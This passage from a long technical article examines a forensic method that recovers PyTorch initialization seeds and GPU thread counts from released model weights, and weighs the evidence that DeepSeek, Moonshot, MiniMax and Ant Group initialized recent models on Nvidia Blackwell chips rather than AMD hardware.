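The demonstration makes the idea easy to grasp, but a picture is a weak test of whether weights keep their exact starting values. The eye combines information from many neighboring weights, so a face can remain recognizable after every number in it has changed. A digit classifier may also have weights that get no gradient at all, like the rows of unseen tokens. If the corners of the images are always black and the software represents black as zero, the weights attached to those corners never affect the result.

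It is doubtful whether the result carries over to large models, which train for much longer. If a small network trains for 10,000 steps with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch's default decay coefficient of 0.01 shrinks its starting values by only about 10 percent. A coefficient of 1 shrinks them by a factor of e¹⁰, as in the 500,000-step example for a large model. By this measure, DeepSeek's training runs resemble the exception in DePue's demonstration more than the cases in which the pictures survived. The demonstration therefore doesn't establish that ordinary weights in V4 kept a usable trace, and doing so would require a measurement on the models themselves.

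### Earlier research on seeds and ancestry

Other researchers have found lasting effects of the seed in language models, mostly by studying the models' outputs. An untrained model prefers some tokens to others because of its random weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these preferences as a fingerprint. According to its abstract, they are weak but remain statistically detectable throughout training. The abstract reports experiments on models built like Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

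*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how to make such a comparison when only two trained models are available. The method averages each model's outputs over many inputs, identifies the outputs each model favors most, and measures how well these preferences agree. Models that share an origin correlate only weakly, but they tend to score higher than unrelated models. This suggests that random starting values still affect a model's outputs long after training begins. It doesn't show that individual weights stay close to their starting values, since a preference in the outputs could persist while the weights that produce it change.

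*AWM* (2025) compares the weights directly and gets much stronger results. It perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in a set of 150, including models that developers had trained further on as many as 5.5 trillion tokens. But these models descended from trained ones, so much of what they share could come from the earlier training. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how long random starting values survive.

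*Independence Tests for Language Models* comes closer to DePue's statistical problem. It tests whether two models were trained independently and treats only their starting weights as random, so two models with different seeds count as independent even if they were trained on the same data. The same reasoning applies to a candidate seed. If the seed is wrong, the numbers it generates are unrelated to the published weights, however the model was trained, so chance alone determines how well they match.

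These methods help establish whether models are related. DePue's question is about a single model, so he doesn't need a second one for comparison, but the trace he looks for has to be in the weights, not just in the outputs.

### What rounding leaves behind

Developers often round a model's weights before releasing them to make the files smaller. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps roughly two or three significant digits. Formats with 8 or 4 bits have far fewer possible values, so they usually store a shared scale for each group of weights to fit those values to the group's range.

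According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model on older AMD chips, the released V4-Flash stores its routed experts in a 4-bit format, FP4, and most of its other weights in an 8-bit format, FP8. Routed experts are parts of the model that it uses selectively, activating 6 of the 256 in each layer for each token. Based on the dimensions in DeepSeek's report, these experts hold about 277 billion of the model's 284 billion weights.

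The table shows what rounding does to the pair of starting weights calculated earlier, 0.01905 and 0.01384, if the largest weight in the group is 0.08 for FP8 and 0.04 for FP4.

| Format | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 0.01905 | 0.01384 |
| BF16 | 0.01904 | 0.01385 |
| FP8 | 0.01857 | 0.01429 |
| FP4 | 0.01563 | 0.01563 |

In FP4, the two weights become identical. Someone can still regenerate the starting values, round them the same way and check for exact matches, but each match is weaker evidence. With these starting values, two unrelated weights match by chance roughly once in 14 times in FP4, compared with once in 1,000 in BF16. FP4 also hides small differences between chips, so it would be a poor format for telling Nvidia from AMD.

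Developers often keep the embedding in a more precise format, which helps DePue's method. DeepSeek did so when it trained V3, and it may have done the same for V4-Flash, whose remaining weights are described as "mostly" FP8.

Precision matters more if decay has shrunk the untouched rows. BF16 can represent extremely small numbers with the same relative precision as larger ones, so it preserves the pattern even in a row that has shrunk by a factor of 93,000. FP8 may lose the pattern, because DeepSeek's FP8 format uses one scale for each block of 128 rows and 128 columns. If the block also contains trained rows with weights as large as 0.08, the smallest nonzero magnitude it can represent is about 0.00000035. A typical weight in the shrunken row would be about 0.0000002, so nearly all of the row's weights would round to zero or to that smallest magnitude.

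Rounding does much less damage to the weak resemblance between ordinary weights and their starting values. For values on a bell curve, keeping only the sign of each weight still preserves about 80 percent of a weak correlation (the exact factor is √(2/π)). FP4 keeps the sign and some of the size, so it preserves more. The billions of expert weights in V4-Flash therefore remain usable in principle, as long as training didn't erase the resemblance.

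## Searching for the seed and thread count and measuring chance agreement

To find the seed and thread count that produced a model's starting values, DePue had to guess both and check each guess against the published weights. Unemployment Labs says its search included about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout.

The search can't start from a rough guess and improve it. Philox scrambles the seed so thoroughly that seeds 41 and 42 produce unrelated lists, and a thread count that is off by a single SM puts almost every number in the wrong position. The search therefore has to test the exact combination of seed and thread count and distinguish it from trillions of wrong ones.

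### The search step by step

Owen summarizes DePue's procedure in a few lines. Written out in full, a search of this kind works as follows:

1. Divide the usable weights into a search set and a held-out set.
2. Choose a candidate, which is one seed combined with one layout.
3. For each weight in the search set, use the layout to find the thread and draw that would have filled its position, and generate that number.
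4. Score how well the generated numbers agree with the published weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every candidate, and keep the one with the best score.
6. Score the winner on the held-out set without changing anything.

A simple way to score a candidate is to multiply each published weight by the candidate's value at the same position and add up the products. Suppose four published weights, in units of their typical size, are 1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and −1.1. A candidate with the values 1.0, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.9 has mostly similar values in the same positions and scores 2.58. If the same four values come in the order −0.9, 0.5, 1.0, −0.6, the products partly cancel and the score is −0.32. The right seed with the wrong thread count reorders the values in this way.

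### What a candidate has to include

The thread count is one part of a layout. Large developers spread a model over many GPUs, and each GPU may fill only its own piece of a block. In a table with 4,096 columns, the weight in row 1,000 and column 10 (counting from zero) is at position 4,096,010. If two GPUs each fill half the columns, the same weight is at position 2,048,010 of the first GPU's piece, and a different thread fills it.

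A developer may also rearrange the weights between initialization and release, for instance by joining several blocks into one or swapping rows and columns. Anyone searching the published files has to undo these changes or try the likely arrangements. A candidate also needs the right offset, the place on each thread's list where the block begins.

The GPUs may also use different seeds. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, takes a base seed, 1234 by default, and adds small fixed amounts to it depending on each GPU's role. A search that tried only the base seed would miss the blocks generated from these adjusted seeds.

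PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion different seeds, because seeds can be 64 bits long. If DePue had picked 6 trillion of them at random, he would have had a 1 in 3 million chance of including the right one, even if he already knew the layout. A search of this size can succeed only if engineers choose seeds that are easy to guess, and they often choose small numbers such as 42 or 1234. Combining all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with 1,400 layouts would also give about 6 trillion combinations.

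### How 6 trillion combinations can be tried

Regenerating whole blocks would take far too long. V4-Flash's input table has about 524 million weights. Judging by the number of operations in Philox's ten rounds, a modern data-center GPU can run very roughly 100 billion Philox steps per second. At that speed, filling the table once for each of 6 trillion candidates would take one GPU about 250 years.

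This is unnecessary because Philox can generate any single number directly. If a row still holds its starting values almost exactly, the search can generate one value in that row and compare it with the published weight. An unrelated BF16 value matches only about once in 1,000 times, so this first comparison eliminates 99.9 percent of the wrong candidates. Five comparisons would leave an expected 0.006 wrong candidates out of 6 trillion. Because nearly all candidates fail the first comparison, the average candidate needs barely more than one Philox step, and the whole search could take a single GPU about a minute.

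Weak traces take much more computation to search. If the correlation between the published weights and their starting values is only 0.005, distinguishing the right candidate from 6 trillion wrong ones takes about 2.6 million weights. Scoring that many weights for every candidate would take one GPU about 15 months, or 100 GPUs a little under five days. A well-funded group could afford this, but if the model also had a few preserved rows, someone could use them to find the seed in minutes and then test only a handful of candidates on the ordinary weights.

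Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, a news item on a software vendor's website, reports that DePue's analysis compares "thousands of values" from preserved and trained weights. If so, the search must have relied mainly on well-preserved weights, because in a sample of 4,096 weights the right candidate needs a correlation of about 0.125 to beat the best chance match. That is 25 times the 0.005 in the example above.

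It may also be possible to recover a seed without trying so many. Philox was designed for speed and statistical quality, not secrecy. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks on both Philox and Threefry that take little computation. An attack that worked backward from the output would probably need several nearly exact numbers, so it would be more useful on preserved rows than on ordinary weights.

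### From correlation to sigma

Even a wrong candidate agrees with the weights a little, by luck. The size of this accidental agreement depends on the number of weights, n. The correlation between the published weights and unrelated random numbers averages zero, and its typical distance from zero is 1/√n. That distance is one sigma. A measured correlation of r is therefore

r ÷ (1/√n) = r√n

sigma above zero.

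Across 10,000 weights, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.01, so a trace with a correlation of 0.005 can't be distinguished from chance. Across 1 million weights, the typical chance correlation falls to 0.001, and the same trace reaches 5 sigma. Across 100 million weights, it reaches 50 sigma.

The trace is equally faint in all three cases. At a correlation of 0.005, the starting values account for only 1 part in 40,000 of the variation in the published weights. Someone who guessed that each weight had kept its starting sign would be right 50.16 percent of the time. Over 100 million weights, that is about 159,000 more correct guesses than the 50 million expected by chance. Luck would typically change the count by only about 5,000, so the evidence that a trace exists is overwhelming, even though the trace is useless for predicting any single weight.

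A high sigma can come from a few well-preserved weights or from a huge number of weights that have changed almost completely. The table shows how many weights each score requires.

| Correlation with starting values | 8 sigma | 20 sigma | 49 sigma | 1,385 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 64 | 400 | 2,401 | 1.9 million |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 192 million |
| 0.005 | 2.6 million | 16 million | 96 million | 77 billion |

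Unemployment Labs reports a best score for each of the six models, ranging from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The weakest individual test in its report reaches 20 sigma. These scores don't rank the models by how much of their starting values they kept. A row of 4,096 weights gives at most 64 sigma even when every weight is exact, so a score of 49 could come from a single perfectly preserved row.

The highest score, 1,385, probably belongs to V4-Flash. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), reports that DePue selected 469 rows of that model for a test on physical chips. With 4,096 weights in each row, the rows contain 1,921,024 weights, and the square root of that number is 1,386. The formula gives a score of 1,385 if nearly all of these weights still hold their starting values. The match could be a coincidence, but it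 suggests that the top score comes from a modest number of almost untouched weights rather than a faint pattern spread across billions.

Emergent mistakenly describes the range as "statistical confidence" and connects it directly to the identification of Blackwell chips. The scores measure how poorly chance explains the match between a candidate and the weights. Other explanations for the match have to be considered separately.

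### The best of 6 trillion chance scores

Trying more candidates makes a high score by chance more likely. A single wrong candidate has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of scoring above 5 sigma, so among 6 trillion wrong candidates, about 1.7 million would score that high.

The highest chance score to expect follows from the shape of the bell curve. The probability that a wrong candidate scores above z sigma falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N candidates, about one reaches the level at which N × e^(−z²/2) equals 1. Solving for z gives

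z ≈ √(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 6 trillion candidates, ln N is 29.4 and z is about 7.7, in line with the figure of about 8 from Unemployment Labs. The approximation is slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 7.4. The chance that even one of 6 trillion wrong candidates scores above 8 is only about 0.4 percent, so 8 is a cautious threshold.

The weakest test, at 20 sigma, is far above this level. The odds of a single wrong candidate scoring that high are about 3 in 10⁸⁹. Multiplied by 6 trillion to cover the whole search, the odds are still less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. At 49 sigma, the lowest of the six best scores, the corresponding odds are less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰.

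A mistake in DePue's count of his attempts would hardly matter, because the expected best score grows extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts. If he had made a million times as many comparisons, for example by scoring each combination on many models and many blocks, it would rise only from 7.7 to 9.3 sigma. Another factor of a million would bring it to 10.7. A search would need about 10⁸⁷ attempts to reach 20 sigma by luck, far more than the number of possible seeds multiplied by any plausible number of layouts.

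The candidates are not fully independent, since two layouts with the same seed can agree at the beginning of a block. This makes the correction slightly too strict, because partly overlapping candidates are less likely to produce a high score by chance than the same number of independent ones.

### Whether the weights have to be independent

Trained weights are far from independent. Rows for related words resemble each other, and some columns contain much larger numbers than others. If 100 million weights carried only as much information as 1 million independent ones, a score of 50 sigma would fall to 5 sigma, below what the search should produce by luck.

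Fortunately for the method, only the generated numbers need to be independent. Call the published weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the candidate's values g₁, g₂ and so on, scaled so that their standard deviation is 1. The score in sigma is

(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) ÷ √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

When the seed is wrong, the g values are random numbers, independent of each other and of the weights. Each product then varies by an amount that depends on the size of its weight. The denominator accounts for exactly that variation, so the chance scores have a standard deviation of 1, even if every weight in a row is identical.

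The calculation can fail if the same generated numbers appear more than once. Suppose a program resets the seed before each of 60 layers, so that every layer starts with identical values. If the layers' trained weights also resembled one another, an accidental agreement in one layer would appear in all the others and be counted up to 60 times in the score. In the worst case, the spread of chance scores would be √60, or about 7.7, times the calculated value, and a reported 49 sigma would be about 6.3.

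That worst case is unlikely, because separate layers would have to end up almost identical after training. It is also easy to detect, because a search produces trillions of scores from wrong candidates and their spread can be measured directly. If the spread is close to 1, the formula works for that model. If it is 3, every score needs to be divided by 3, and a score of 49 would still be about 16.

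### What the held-out weights add

The winning candidate's search score is inflated because it won partly by luck. A wrong candidate that scored 7.4 sigma on the search set should score about zero on other weights, give or take 1, because it has no real connection with them. The right candidate should score well again. With a correlation of 0.005, for instance, it would score 10 sigma on a search set of 4 million weights and 49 sigma on a held-out set of 96 million.

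Only one candidate reaches the held-out test, so its score there doesn't need correcting for 6 trillion attempts, and 5 sigma would already be strong evidence. Scores of 49 or more easily survive that correction anyway, so the test is useful mainly for catching choices that nobody included in the count.

Choosing which rows to score can do more damage than trying many seeds. Imagine that someone takes a wrong seed, scores each of the 128,000 rows in V4-Flash's input table, and keeps the 469 rows that happen to match best. These rows would average about 3 sigma each. Combining them as if they had been the only rows in the test would give

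3 × √469 ≈ 65 sigma

from luck alone. This is higher than the best score for at least one of DePue's six models, and the correction for 6 trillion combinations wouldn't catch it, because it counts the seeds and layouts but not the possible selections of rows.

Luck of this kind can't explain the V4-Flash result. The selected rows in the example would each have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the generated values, while almost all of DePue's 469 rows have correlations above 0.99. For models with fainter traces, fixing both the candidate and the choice of weights before looking at the held-out score protects against such luck. According to Owen, DePue tested the winning combination on held-out weights "without adjusting it".

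Checking held-out weights at other positions in the same block is enough to detect a seed that matched by chance. Predicting held-out weights in a different block is a harder test because it also requires the right shape and the right starting place on each thread's list.

Someone who had found Kimi K3's seed could also test it on K3.1-Pro without another search. But since K3.1-Pro may be a later version of K3, a second match would mainly confirm that the models are related and add little evidence about the original hardware.

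### How clearly the right thread count wins

A match identifies a chip family only if the right thread count scores higher than the others with the same seed. A high score alone isn't enough, because all three layouts fill the first 270,336 positions of a block identically from the same offset. If those positions still held their starting values exactly, they would score 520 sigma for Hopper and for both types of Blackwell chip, which would make the seed certain but leave the chip unknown.

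DePue tested different numbers of SMs. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) describes a chart from the report that compares the resulting correlations. The correlation peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, 148 for V4-Flash and 152 for Kimi K3.

The correct thread count should beat a wrong one by nearly its whole score. If a Blackwell layout scores 49 sigma on a block of 67 million positions, and the trace is equally strong throughout, Hopper's layout should score about 0.2, plus or minus 1 for chance, because the two layouts agree on only 0.4 percent of the positions. The layouts for 148 and 152 SMs agree on slightly more, about 0.45 percent, which makes no practical difference. In the reserved rows at the end of a table, the layouts don't overlap at all, so a wrong thread count should score about zero even if the right one scores 1,385.

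An SM count close to the correct one scores no better than a distant one. Changing the count from 148 to 149 adds 2,048 threads, which moves draw 3 of every thread by 6,144 positions. The correct count should therefore appear as a single spike above a flat background. If another count scored half as high, that would be a sign of a problem, perhaps that the test relied too much on the beginning of the block.

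Although the numbers 148 and 152 are close, their layouts differ about as much as those of Hopper and Blackwell, so DePue is unlikely to have mixed up the two types of Blackwell chip by chance.

### When errors in the software model matter more than chance

Once the odds of an accidental match are below 1 in 10⁷⁵, higher scores add almost no confidence in the result. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mistake in the analysis creates false matches, that chance is far greater than the chance of an accidental match, and it is the same at 20 sigma as at 1,385 sigma.

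In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos had apparently traveled faster than light, with a significance of 6 sigma. The main cause was a badly connected fiber-optic cable that delayed a timing signal. Collecting more neutrinos would have increased the sigma without correcting the error.

Most errors in DePue's method would destroy a match instead of creating one. If he had used the wrong formula for the draws, skipped the wrong stretch of a list or misunderstood the shape of a block, the generated values would be unrelated to the weights. PyTorch's documentation, as Jones points out, warns that the same seed may give different results on different versions and platforms, or on a CPU instead of a GPU. Such differences make a match harder to find, but they don't explain how a wrong description of the software could predict thousands of weights correctly.

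The dangerous errors are those that still produce a match. One is a bug that lets the published weights influence the candidate values they are supposed to test. For example, if a program accidentally copied part of the model file into the candidate, both the search and the held-out test would show an excellent match. Duplicate rows on both sides of the split could also make a held-out test easier than it looks.

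Another possible error is a wrong explanation for a correct thread count. If other hardware or software also used 303,104 threads and followed the same rule, it would produce the same layout and the same score as a B200. The AMD MI300X in its unusual configuration is such a case, so checking the positions of more weights could not exclude it. Excluding it would require a difference in the values themselves or evidence from outside the weights, such as tests on models whose hardware is known.

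Other people can check for some of these errors. According to Jones, DePue has published a repository with selected rows and scripts for five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3. Jones notes that releasing code is not independent replication. Running the scripts shows whether they produce the reported matches, but it repeats any mistaken assumptions they contain. A stronger check would be to download the original model files, write a separate program from PyTorch's source code, and choose the held-out rows independently. On November 16, four days after the report came out, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of the findings.

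## Reproducing the weights on a physical B300 and excluding AMD chips

Rerunning the initialization in ordinary PyTorch on a real chip can catch mistakes in a search program. DePue did this for two of the six models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Antipov reports that he used three physical Nvidia chips (an H100, a B300 and a GB200) and that the B300 regenerated 445 rows of V4-Flash's weights bit for bit.

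A run like this needs little preparation and only one rented chip. Someone gives PyTorch the seed and offset that the search found, creates an empty tensor of the right shape on the chip, and fills it from a normal distribution with the right standard deviation. They then round the values to the released file's format and compare them with the published rows. V4-Flash's full input table is about 1 gigabyte in BF16, and a B300 should fill it in a few milliseconds.

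### The 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DePue compared 469 rows. The B300 reproduced 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those were identical in every bit.

Antipov calls them selected rows and doesn't say which tokens they belong to. They are most likely rows of the input table for tokens that never occurred in training, since almost nothing else in a model should stay unchanged during training. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary contained hundreds of numbered placeholders for future tokens, and if V4 inherited them, their rows would be obvious candidates. At 4,096 weights per row, the 445 exact rows hold 1,822,720 values.

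The 469 rows make up about 0.4 percent of the table, and DePue presumably chose them because they already looked well preserved. The 98 percent success rate therefore doesn't describe the table as a whole.

The rows must also be rounded the same way to match bit for bit. PyTorch calculates each starting value in 32 bits. If DeepSeek released this table in BF16, which seems likely, PyTorch could have rounded the values as it filled the block, or DeepSeek could have rounded them before release. Both give the same result for a weight that never changed.

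Weight decay can't have shrunk these 445 rows, because even a 1 percent reduction would have changed most of their values. DeepSeek must have exempted them, or something in its program blocked the decay.

A few appearances in the training text would explain the other 24 rows. If the starting values were around 0.02 in size, one appearance would lower a row's correlation to about 0.997, three appearances in unrelated contexts to about 0.99, and ten to about 0.97. So the 16 close rows could belong to tokens that occurred once or a few times, perhaps in a stray web page, and the other 8 to tokens that occurred more often. If the starting values were smaller, fewer appearances would have the same effect.

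If this explanation is right, DeepSeek is also less likely to have filled the rows at the very end of training, because some training must have followed.

### What a real chip adds to a software reconstruction

DePue's search program has to imitate Philox, PyTorch's rule for assigning positions, and the arithmetic that turns uniform random numbers into normally distributed ones. In a physical run, PyTorch and the chip perform these steps, so a mistake in the imitation can't affect the output.

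The run also rules out the most worrying bug, in which part of the published model leaks into the numbers meant to predict it. A PyTorch seed has at most 64 bits, or 8 bytes, while the exact rows take up about 3.6 million bytes in BF16. A seed, an offset and a few round numbers can't hold that much information, so the agreement must come from the procedure.

The B300 run also tests the thread count directly, because PyTorch derives the number from the chip, whereas the search program tried 303,104 as a candidate. The exact rows confirm that a real chip running stock software produces the layout the search found.

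Philox uses only whole numbers, so every correct implementation gives identical results. The Box-Muller transform uses a logarithm, a square root, a sine and a cosine, and a computer has to round the results. A widely used standard specifies how to round a square root but leaves more freedom in rounding the others. For sine and cosine, Nvidia's cuRAND library uses a fast version that runs on dedicated circuits in the chip, and Nvidia publishes only a limit on its error. A CPU program with a more accurate sine will often get a slightly different last digit.

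Rounding the weights to BF16 removes most of these differences but makes a few much larger. For example, 0.019043 and 0.019165 are neighboring BF16 numbers, and the boundary between them is at about 0.019104004. If one chip calculates 0.019104003 and another calculates 0.019104005, the first result rounds down and the second rounds up. Rounding has then turned a difference of about 0.00001 percent into one of 0.6 percent, which is easy to see in the published file.

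These rare boundary cases don't noticeably affect the correlation, so a search can ignore them. But they matter for an exact match, and the test that separates Nvidia from AMD is based on them.

### The Kimi K3 run

For Kimi K3, DePue had only 13 surviving rows. Antipov reports that a GB200 with the recovered seed reproduced all of them, but doesn't say whether they matched bit for bit or only closely.

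Thirteen rows are enough to confirm the seed and the layout. If K3's rows have 7,168 weights each, like those of the earlier Kimi K2, thirteen rows hold 93,184 values. A correlation of 0.99 over that many values is about 302 sigma, while chance could produce about 8 sigma in the whole search.

The two runs cover both Blackwell layouts, since the B300 has 148 SMs and the GB200 has 152. Unemployment Labs mentions no physical run for the other four models. The software reconstruction found the thread count for those, but the runs on V4-Flash and K3 show that real chips produce the layouts the reconstruction relies on. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so the GB200 run also supports the result for K3.1-Pro.

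### B200 or B300, Hopper or Blackwell

A B200 should produce the same layout as a B300, so the successful run on a B300 doesn't mean that DeepSeek used one. Likewise, the GB200 run doesn't show whether Moonshot used a GB200 or a GB300.

The H100 couldn't reproduce the V4-Flash rows. This is a useful control, but it doesn't show whether Hopper and Blackwell calculate differently. Stock PyTorch starts 270,336 threads on an H100, so almost every number ends up in the wrong position even if the two chips compute identical sines and logarithms.

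Anyone with access to both chips could easily test whether the two generations round in the same way. They could fill a large block on each from the same seed and offset, keep all 32 bits, and compare the first positions, which get the same draws on every chip. If the values are identical, the rounding is the same. If some differ, the weights might contain a second sign of the generation, independent of the thread count.

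Until someone publishes such a comparison, the safest assumption is that the distinction between Hopper and Blackwell depends only on the thread count. If so, an H100 running a modified kernel with 303,104 threads might match the V4-Flash rows as well as a B300 does.

That is still strong evidence if the developer used unmodified PyTorch. Nvidia's full Hopper design has 144 SMs, of which the H100 SXM uses 132. An administrator can restrict a program to some of a chip's SMs but can't add more. A reading of 148 therefore can't come from any Hopper chip or from the older A100, whose full design has 128.

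### Other chips with the same thread count

Nvidia's recent consumer cards have 1,536 threads per SM, so no whole number of SMs gives either Blackwell thread count. A chip with 2,048 threads per core needs exactly 148 or 152 cores to match.

| Chip | Cores | Threads per core | Thread count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 78 | 2,048 | 159,744 |
| Nvidia A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 221,184 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 170 | 1,536 | 261,120 |
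| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell | 188 | 1,536 | 288,768 |
| Full Hopper design | 144 | 2,048 | 294,912 |
| AMD MI300X, whole chip | 304 | 2,048 | 622,592 |
| AMD MI300X, 152 cores | 152 | 2,048 | 311,296 |
| AMD MI300X, 148 cores | 148 | 2,048 | 303,104 |

The MI300X is a data-center chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. AMD calls its cores compute units. PyTorch's code for AMD chips is largely translated automatically from its Nvidia code, so it assigns positions by the same rule. Owen reports that DePue confirmed that an MI300X set to use 148 or 152 compute units reproduces the layouts of the two types of Blackwell chip.

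Unemployment Labs calls AMD "the only alternative we have identified", but that depends on which chips it checked. Some Chinese companies, such as Hygon and MetaX, also make GPUs and adapt PyTorch for them. If their versions kept PyTorch's rule, one of those chips could also produce a Blackwell count, provided its numbers of cores and threads multiplied to the right number.

### The 377 values that separate Nvidia from AMD

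DePue couldn't distinguish an MI300X with 148 compute units from a B300 by layout alone, so he examined the values themselves. According to Owen, he used small differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips perform a single calculation. He found 377 values in V4-Flash for which an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip give different results. The published weights match Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

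Owen doesn't name the calculation, but the number of differences suggests that it was the fast sine or cosine, if DePue took the 377 values from the same 469 rows and the rows are in BF16. Each step between neighboring BF16 numbers contains 65,536 possible 32-bit values. If the two chips' results always differed by the smallest possible 32-bit amount, about 1 value in 65,536 would round differently, or 29 of the 1.92 million in those rows. The actual 377 implies an average difference about 13 times as large. A fast sine could easily be off by that much, but an accurate logarithm rarely would be.

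The remaining 14 values match neither company's chip. Every value in the 445 exact rows equals the B300's, so these 14 probably come from the 24 rows that the B300 didn't reproduce exactly. Those 24 rows are 5 percent of the 469, so about 19 of the 377 values should fall in them by chance. If 14 of roughly 19 match neither chip, most of the weights in those rows have changed since initialization.

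Training would have that effect. A small flaw in the reconstruction would more likely leave one or two wrong values in an otherwise intact row. Counting the mismatches in each of the 24 rows in the published samples should show which explanation is right.

The bit-for-bit result is also evidence against an AMD chip. The 377 differences average about 0.8 per row over 469 rows, so an MI300X would have got at least one value wrong in more than half the rows, even with the right seed and 148 compute units. It would have reproduced only around 200 of the 445 rows the B300 reproduced exactly, though its correlations would have looked just as good.

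For V4-Flash, this rules out AMD chips. If an MI300X had created the starting values, the untouched rows would contain AMD's results in these positions. The test also counts against a chip from any other company, unless its sine rounds exactly as Nvidia's does. It doesn't exclude a different Nvidia chip with modified software, which might calculate the same values as a B300.

### Why the test didn't settle the other five models

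The same comparison was inconclusive for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash. It requires weights that have kept their exact starting values. Ordinary weights correlate only weakly with their starting values, and a difference of about one part in a million between two chips is far too small to affect that correlation.

The comparison doesn't need many exact weights, though. At V4-Flash's rate of one useful value in about 5,100, ten exact rows of 4,096 weights would contain about 8 useful values. Kimi K3's 13 rows would contain about 18 if they are as long as K2's. If all of those matched Nvidia's output, there would be little doubt that Nvidia hardware produced them.

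Since the test failed for K3, its 13 rows are probably close to their starting values but not identical to them. Weight decay could have caused this, since it changes the values but barely affects the correlation. Alternatively, Moonshot may have drawn its starting values from a uniform distribution, which needs no logarithm, sine or cosine. In that case, there may be no differences between Nvidia and AMD chips to compare.

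### How unlikely AMD is for those five

Unemployment Labs considers AMD "very unlikely" for the five models because, according to Owen, a lab would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is stronger for 148 compute units than for 152.

The MI300X has eight compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, with 38 active compute units each, for a total of 304. AMD's Linux driver lists modes that present a chip with eight dies to software as one, two, four or eight separate devices. An administrator who chose two would get devices with four dies and 152 compute units each, and a GB200 has 152 SMs. The later MI325X also has 304 compute units and could produce the same coincidence.

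Nothing similar leads to 148. Using 148 units on an AMD chip would mean using 37 on each of four dies, or some other irregular selection, and a lab would gain nothing by leaving the rest idle. If MiniMax-M3's reading of 148 came from an AMD chip, someone must have chosen that number for no apparent reason.

The other four models have readings of 152, which a lab could have produced on AMD chips by using an existing mode that splits each chip in two. That would be a strange choice for training a large model, because it doubles the number of devices that have to exchange data and halves the memory available to each. Splitting chips makes more sense for running several small models or sharing a chip between customers. A lab that moved to AMD would normally use whole chips, and its models would have readings of 304.

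As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for every ten labs that start models on GB200s or GB300s, one uses MI300Xs, and that one in twenty of those AMD users splits its chips in half. About one in 200 readings of 152 would then come from AMD, and a far smaller share of readings of 148.

The argument about configuring a whole cluster, however, assumes that the lab created the starting weights on the machines it used for training. An engineer could instead have created them on one shared development machine, where split chips are less surprising. This would be awkward for a model the size of V4-Pro or K3, but it wouldn't require reconfiguring a cluster.

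Evidence from outside the weights also favors Nvidia for some of the models. Months before DePue published his report, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," according to Tom's Hardware. The GB300 has 152 SMs, the number DePue found for K3. A count of 148 would also have indicated Blackwell, but it wouldn't have matched a GB300 in its normal configuration.

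The outside evidence for DeepSeek is less specific. The US official's statement about Blackwell, which the Deccan Herald reported before V4's release, didn't distinguish between V4-Pro and V4-Flash. But DeepSeek released both in the same month, and the 377-value test shows that DeepSeek had access to Nvidia chips with the right properties when it created V4-Flash.

| Model | Reading | What AMD would require | Other evidence for Nvidia |
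|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 148 | Excluded by the 377-value test | US official's statement about DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 152 | MI300X split in half | The same statement, and the result for V4-Flash |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro | 152 | MI300X split in half | US official named the GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 148 | An uneven selection of compute units | Earlier models match Hopper |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | MI300X split in half | Earlier model matches Hopper |

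The case against AMD is weakest for Ling-3.1-flash. Its count is the one that AMD's driver could produce without special effort, and officials' accusations concerned DeepSeek and Moonshot, not Ant Group. The remaining evidence is that Ling-3.0-flash, released two months earlier, matches Hopper, so Ant Group was recently using Nvidia chips and software. Ant Group could have switched to split AMD chips within those two months, but a move to the next Nvidia generation is a much simpler explanation.

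In the X post announcing the findings, quoted by PC Format, DePue claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that all four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. The evidence against AMD chips is conclusive for V4-Flash, but for the other five models, his report more accurately calls their use "very unlikely". AMD's MI300X also needs a US license for export to China, so a company that had used it would still have to explain how it got access to restricted chips.

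## Testing the method on models whose hardware is known

DePue's method assumes that AI companies initialize models with ordinary PyTorch on the same kind of chip they later use for training. His runs on physical chips show which layouts a B300 and a GB200 produce, but they don't test that assumption. To test it, he needed models whose developers had already named their hardware. Unemployment Labs counts 24 such models, and DePue's readings match the developers' statements for all 24.

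Developers normally disclose the chips they used for training, but DePue's method identifies the chip that created the model's starting values. If the two match, this suggests both that he found the right thread count and that the company used the same kind of chip to initialize and train the model. If a company had initialized its model on an old development server, DePue's result would have been correct but would have contradicted the disclosure.

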